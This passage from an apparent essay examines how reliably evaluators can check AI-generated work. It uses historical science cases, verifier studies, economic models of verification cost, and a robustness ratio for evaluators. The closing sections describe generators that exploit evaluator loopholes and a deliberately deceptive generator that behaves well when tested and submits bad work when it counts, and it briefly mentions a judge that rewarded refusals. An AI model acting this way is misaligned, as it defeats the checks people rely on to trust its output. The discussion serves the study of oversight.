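An evaluator can also give a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a theory. Suppose an astronomer in 1543 gives the Sun-centred theory a 10% chance of being right. If the Earth stands still, astronomers will certainly see no shift in the stars. If it moves, the chance of seeing no shift is perhaps 50%, because the stars might be too far away for the shift to be visible. Seeing no shift then lowers the theory's chance from 10% to about 5%. A yes-or-no evaluator would discard the theory, but a 5% chance is a reason for a few people to keep working on it.

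Other examples from the interview are harder to answer. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory said it should be. Astronomers proposed an unknown planet and found Neptune almost exactly where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted it. Mercury's orbit also differed from Newton's prediction, by 43 arcseconds per century, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Nobody could have told beforehand that the same reasoning would be right for Uranus but wrong for Mercury.

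Better data can make a good idea look worse. In 1815, the chemist William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5, and more careful measurements gave 35.46, which is not even a simple fraction. A bigger budget for measuring chlorine would therefore have strengthened the case against Prout. Chemists learned only about a century later that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

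These cases rule out a fast evaluator that can always pick the winning theory from the data at hand, but not a slow one that funds people to work on several theories and adjusts each theory's share of the funding as evidence comes in. In the interview, Patel similarly suggests that AI scientists should start with different biases and pursue rival research programmes, possibly for a long time.

This is laborious because most surprising results have dull explanations. The Pioneer spacecraft drifted slightly off course, which looked like a possible failure of general relativity, but the accepted explanation is that they gave off slightly more heat in one direction. Nielsen roughly estimates that 99.9% of such anomalies turn out this way. An evaluator that dismissed all of them would be right 999 times out of 1,000 but would miss the one that changed physics. Investigating all 1,000 would take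 an enormous amount of work.

AI could speed up the theoretical part of this work, but researchers would still have to wait for a better telescope. A thousand copies of one model might also share the same preferences and so all pursue the same research programme. One could test whether an evaluator allocates effort well by training it only on texts from before a discovery and asking it to divide a research budget among the theories of the time. The test would have to include theories that failed, since successful ones like Copernicus's are more likely to be remembered.

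### A generator that outgrows its evaluator

An evaluator that works today may fail later if it stays the same while the generator improves. The generator's obvious mistakes disappear first, so those that remain are more likely to be ones the evaluator can't detect. The evaluator's approval could then become worthless without any visible change in the evaluator itself.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested part of this argument with 15 language models. Each model solved problems and checked the solutions of all 15. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the evaluators caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones.

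A stronger evaluator did not always help. With strong generators, or with very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The evaluators were also worse at recognizing correct answers to harder problems, which is discouraging for using them on unsolved problems.

These models are old and the problems had known answers, but the result agrees with Iyengar's finding on coding tasks. In practice, a weaker generator whose mistakes are easy to catch can be nearly as good as a stronger one. Using GPT-4o as the evaluator closed about three-quarters of the gap between Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

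The argument doesn't apply to exact checks, such as a test for overlapping hexagons. For other problems, developers can train the evaluator too. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a trained evaluator can stay accurate while a generator revises its work in response to the evaluator's objections. The evaluator checks a chain of reasoning one step at a time.

A good evaluator can turn a weak generator into a reliable one. Suppose a generator gets each of ten steps right half the time. It will complete the whole chain correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. If a perfect evaluator checks each step before the generator continues, the generator needs about two attempts per step, or 20 in total.

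The guarantee covers a generator that adapts to objections but is not retrained, and new problems that resemble the ones in training. It does not extend to a much stronger generator or to a problem unlike any that people have solved. Developers who improve both models together also need a source of new information. *The Future of Facts* cites theoretical work in which a model that improves itself by its own judgment eventually becomes as good at producing answers as at checking them, and then can no longer improve by checking its own answers.

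### When output grows faster than checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues for pessimism on the basis of costs. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. AI will therefore do more work that people can't afford to check. Companies will use that work anyway, because they get the profits while others bear part of the risk. The paper concludes that the economy could fill up with output that looks good but is not what anyone wanted.

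The supply of human checkers may also shrink. Experts learn by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer people will become experts. Those who remain may write down what they know as training data for the systems that replace them.

In the paper's terms, packing hexagons is in the "safe industrial zone", where work is cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Proposing new diets is in the "runaway risk zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Research ideas seem close to the runaway risk zone. Participants in an experiment by Si and colleagues took about 100 hours to carry out each idea, so testing all 4,000 ideas that the researchers' system generated per topic would take about 400,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work.

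The paper presents an economic model and doesn't measure how fast the gap is growing. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports one supporting figure, that AI systems went from solving 4.4% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench to 71.7% in a year. That shows rapid progress in producing solutions, but automatic tests graded them, so the figure is weak evidence about work that only people can check.

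*LLM verification* disputes the premise that checking will remain laborious, arguing that language models also make checking easier and may be better referees than authors. In the essay's simple model, a person has several ideas of unknown value and can spend effort to learn the value of any one of them. The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea's value exceeds a threshold, which is higher when checks take less effort.

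Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The table shows the average value of the chosen idea minus the cost of the checks.

| Ideas available | Each check costs 2 | Each check costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 90.7 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 97.9 |

If checking each idea takes a lot of resources, going from 10 ideas to 100 adds less than 1 point, because the person stops at the first idea worth 80 or more. If checking takes few resources, the same increase adds about 7 points. Efficient generation is therefore worth much more when checking is also efficient, which gives AI companies a reason to invest in both.

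The calculation assumes that a check reveals the true value, but a judge model's verdict may not. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. *LLM verification* itself describes a related danger. Readers used to treat polish as a sign of careful work, but language models can produce it with little effort. Making checks easier helps only if they measure quality more directly than polish does.

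The economic argument also applies less to discovery than to the use of AI in business. An untested molecule in a database harms nobody, and a laboratory can leave most of its candidates untested if it finds a good one among those it tests. The danger starts when somebody announces or uses an unchecked result. Catalini and colleagues don't consider the bleak outcome they describe inevitable. They recommend investing in human training and in tools for monitoring AI, and making companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

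### Random, trained and deliberate errors

A chemist can trust the same evaluator with one generator and not with another. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses this with two numbers. The first is the evaluator's detection rate, β. The second, α†, is its worst-case false-positive rate, the highest rate at which any generator could get wrong answers accepted. The evaluator is robust at level Λ if:

β ÷ α† ≥ Λ, where Λ is greater than 1

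On ordinary molecules, the binding program accepted 90% of the useful ones and 5% of the useless ones, a ratio of 18. Suppose it also accepts 90% of the molecules in one useless family. If a generator has settled on that family, the ratio is 1, and the program's approval is no evidence that a molecule is useful.

If the generator errs at random, testing an evaluator on a sample of the generator's errors can justify trusting it. The sample has to come from the same generator because, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains, an evaluator can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. The sample also has to be large. If 1% of the molecules bind and the program detects 90% of them, its false-positive rate has to be about 0.1% for nine in ten accepted molecules to bind. To show this with 95% confidence, a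 chemist would need to test the program on about 3,000 molecules known not to bind and see it reject every one. If some pass, the chemist should run those again to see whether they pass every time, because repeated checks can't remove the ones that do.

If developers train the generator against the evaluator, they can no longer rely on an error rate measured before training. They need a second evaluator that plays no part in the training, and they have to keep applying it to the highest-scoring candidates as training continues. People should also read some of those candidates, because the second evaluator can fail too, as the gold-standard judge did when it praised refusals. Developers can also train another generator specifically to find bad candidates that the first evaluator passes. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the evaluator's worst-case error rate is at least 30%. If it finds nothing,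 the worst-case rate may still be high, because a stronger generator might succeed. Developers can trust the evaluator only with generators that are no better at finding loopholes than the one in the test, and only while the two evaluators continue to agree.

The hardest case is a generator that deliberately tries to get bad candidates accepted. If it can tell a test from real use, it can submit good work during the test and a bad candidate when the result matters. Three thousand clean results are then little evidence about the next candidate. People need a check that works no matter who produced the candidate or why. They can accept a Lean proof if they have read the statement and definitions themselves, or a packing if their own program confirms it with exact arithmetic. For a molecule, they can have an independent laboratory make a fresh sample and test it.

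No such check exists for whether a research question is important or a new theory is promising. The weak papers in the shadow evaluations seemed to result from poor judgment, not deceit, and better review might have improved them. If the generator were deliberately deceptive, a judge model's approval would not be enough reason to trust such work. People could still use the generator's ideas, but only as suggestions to test for themselves.
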